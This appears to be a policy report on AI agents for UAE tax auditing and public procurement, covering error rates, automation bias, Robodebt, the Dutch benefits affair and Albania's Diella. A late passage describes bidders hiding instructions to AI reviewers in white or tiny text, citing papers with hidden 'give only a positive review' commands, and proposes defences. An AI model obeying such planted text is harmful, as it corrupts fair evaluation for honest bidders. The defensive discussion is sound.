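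A single accuracy figure can also mislead. In this example, the agent gives the right answer for 89.5 per cent of returns, but a program that never flagged anything would be right for 95 per cent while catching no errors. The FTA would therefore have to publish at least the share of real errors the agent catches and the share of its flags that are right.

Improving the software can reduce wrong flags as much as careful review can. If the agent wrongly flagged 5 per cent of correct returns instead of 10 per cent, it would raise 4,750 wrong flags, the same number that remain when reviewers reject half of those raised at the 10 per cent rate. Officials would also have 4,750 fewer flags to check.

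The share of correct flags depends heavily on when in the audit process the FTA uses the agent. Suppose auditors have already picked 1,000 suspicious returns, and 30 per cent of them contain an error. The same agent would raise 240 correct flags and 70 wrong ones, so 77 per cent of its flags would be right. If the FTA tested the agent on open audits and then used it to screen every return, it could expect far more false alarms than the test suggested.

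### Whether reviewers reject wrong advice

Experiments on how people treat automated advice give mixed results, though several find that reviewers miss a large share of its mistakes. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students carried out a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that usually gave good warnings. When the aid failed to warn them of an event, they missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When it told them to do something wrong, they mostly did it, even though their instruments showed the mistake. In tax auditing, the events that the aid failed to report are similar to returns that the agent does not flag.

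Experience helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 46 per cent. That last figure is close to the case above in which reviewers reject only half of the wrong flags. A tax auditor has more time than a radiologist and can ask the taxpayer for an explanation, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but they give reason to doubt that an approval step alone would catch 90 per cent of mistakes.

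The most relevant experiments on officials are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second study, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the country had just been through a scandal over an algorithm. However, participants judged an invented case, and an official with hundreds of real flags to clear has more reason to agree quickly.

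The FTA could measure this by mixing flags it knows are wrong into its reviewers' work and counting how many they reject. It would then know whether they reject closer to 90 per cent of wrong flags or closer to half.

### Tax and benefit systems that went wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of comparing two official records that measure different things. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. The tax office had annual incomes, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software often divided the annual figure by 26. If a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job, the software would show earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which the person had no work and was properly receiving benefits.

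People then had to prove that the debt was wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

Robodebt used simple rules, not an AI agent, but an AI agent auditing tax could make the same averaging mistake. Suppose a UAE toy shop has annual sales of AED 4m, mostly in winter. If software took that figure from the shop's corporate tax return and expected sales of AED 1m in each quarter, a summer quarter with true sales of AED 400,000 would appear to be missing AED 600,000. In the UAE, too, the taxpayer has to prove that the return is right. The shop would be better placed to do so than the Australians were, because businesses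 must keep records and the FTA already has quarterly VAT returns. But UAE tax law allows the FTA to estimate tax when the records do not give an exact figure, whereas Australian law did not allow debts based on averages alone.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how a risk score can mislead the officials meant to check it. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag childcare benefit applications that might contain errors. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. An official reviewed each high-risk application but got no explanation of the score. The authority also made parents repay a whole year's benefits over small mistakes. The wider affair affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

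UAE tax penalties depend on the amount unpaid, so a small mistake should not ruin a company, and most corporate taxpayers are not low-income families. But the risk of bias in the Dutch case could also exist in the UAE. The FTA receives the names of companies' owners and directors from licensing bodies, and most people in the UAE are foreign nationals. The government has not disclosed whether the agent uses nationality, and even if it is left out, a model can often infer it from names, addresses or the type of business. The Dutch problem of officials reviewing cases without being given reasons is easier to avoid, because the agent could give the official the invoices behind each flag instead of only a score.

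*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith, Thomas Hertz and colleagues, 2025) found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), even though the IRS does not record race. The study used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, and estimated taxpayers' race from their names and addresses. Much of the gap was among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The researchers' models suggested that it came largely from a focus on wrongly claimed credits. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would not have produced higher audit rates for Black taxpayers.

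The UAE has no personal income tax and no such credit, so those numbers do not apply there. But the FTA also has to choose what its software looks for. If it rewards an agent for the number of correct flags, the agent will tend to pick small traders with untidy books, because their mistakes are easy to find. A thousand such flags worth AED 10,000 each would bring in AED 10m, a fifth of the AED 50m from 50 cases worth AED 1m each. To check for bias, the FTA could compare wrong flags by business size, sector and owner's nationality.

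The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close the Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS had not finished documenting the AI models it used to select returns for a research sample of audits. Without that documentation, new staff and outside auditors have more difficulty finding faults in the models. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers 200 uses of AI across 11 areas of government, including tax, lists the difficulty of measuring results among the obstacles governments face. The UAE's federal audit body, the UAE Accountability Authority, could ask the FTA for similar documentation.

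### AI in public tenders

The best-known government AI for procurement is Albania's Diella. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online services portal. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, named it minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders, to make them free of corruption. The government did not explain how people would oversee it. In December, a court ordered house arrest for the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella, while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of the agency's own tenders.

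The arrests show that software cannot remove corruption if the officials who control it or write the tenders are corrupt, but they are not evidence that Diella scored bids badly. The same limit applies in the UAE. The comparison is otherwise weak, because the UAE describes its agent as support for procurement teams and has not given it a minister's title or the power to award contracts.

A fair test of bid evaluation would give several models and several human panels the same old tenders, with the names removed, and compare their scores with a careful expert review. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) reports a simpler test, in which AI models chose between pairs of product descriptions, scientific abstracts and film summaries, one written by a person and one by an AI. The models tended to prefer the AI's text, generally more strongly than human judges did. If the UAE's agent had this preference,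 a bidder could gain points by having a chatbot write its proposal. The effect on real bids might be much smaller, because the study used models that are now old and did not give them fixed criteria and weights, as a federal tender would.

A bidder could also try to manipulate the agent by hiding instructions in its bid. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. The instructions were in white or tiny text so that human readers would not see them. A ministry can guard against this by converting each bid to plain visible text and by testing the agent with bids that contain hidden instructions.

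### The case for the agents

The strongest argument for the tax agent is coverage. In the example of 100,000 returns, officials who checked 13,500 at random would find about 675 errors. If they checked the 13,500 returns flagged by the agent instead, they could find 4,000, almost six times as many. This gain makes the 70 per cent of flags that are wrong easier to accept, as long as a wrong flag leads only to a quick look at the file. The comparison slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because auditors already choose cases by signs of risk. To show how much the agent adds, the FTA would need to publish how often auditors find an error in the cases they currently choose.

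People are also less consistent than they tend to think. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters. Two underwriters' prices for the same case typically differed by 55 per cent, when executives had expected about 10 per cent. Tax auditors and bid evaluators may differ similarly. An agent can apply the same test to everyone, although AI models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The FTA could check for this cheaply by running each file through the agent twice.

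An agent applies rules consistently, so its mistakes are more widespread but easier to fix. One auditor's misreading of an export rule affects only that auditor's cases, while the same error in an agent could lead it to wrongly flag every exporter it checks. Once someone notices the error, the FTA can correct the agent and rerun all the affected files, which it could hardly do with the work of hundreds of auditors.

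Speed can benefit taxpayers as well as the government. The penalty for unpaid tax includes 1 per cent of the unpaid amount for each month, so a company that underpaid by AED 100,000 by mistake would save AED 6,000 if its audit ended six months sooner. A company with correct accounts would spend less time answering questions. In procurement, faster preparation could let a ministry give bidders the full 30 business days to respond, instead of the minimum 15, without delaying the contract.

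The FTA could test many of these benefits without putting any taxpayer at risk. It could run the agent on audits it closed in 2024 and 2025, with the outcomes hidden, and compare the agent's findings with the auditors' results and any later corrections on appeal. The audited companies were already under suspicion, so the test would also need a random sample of ordinary returns.
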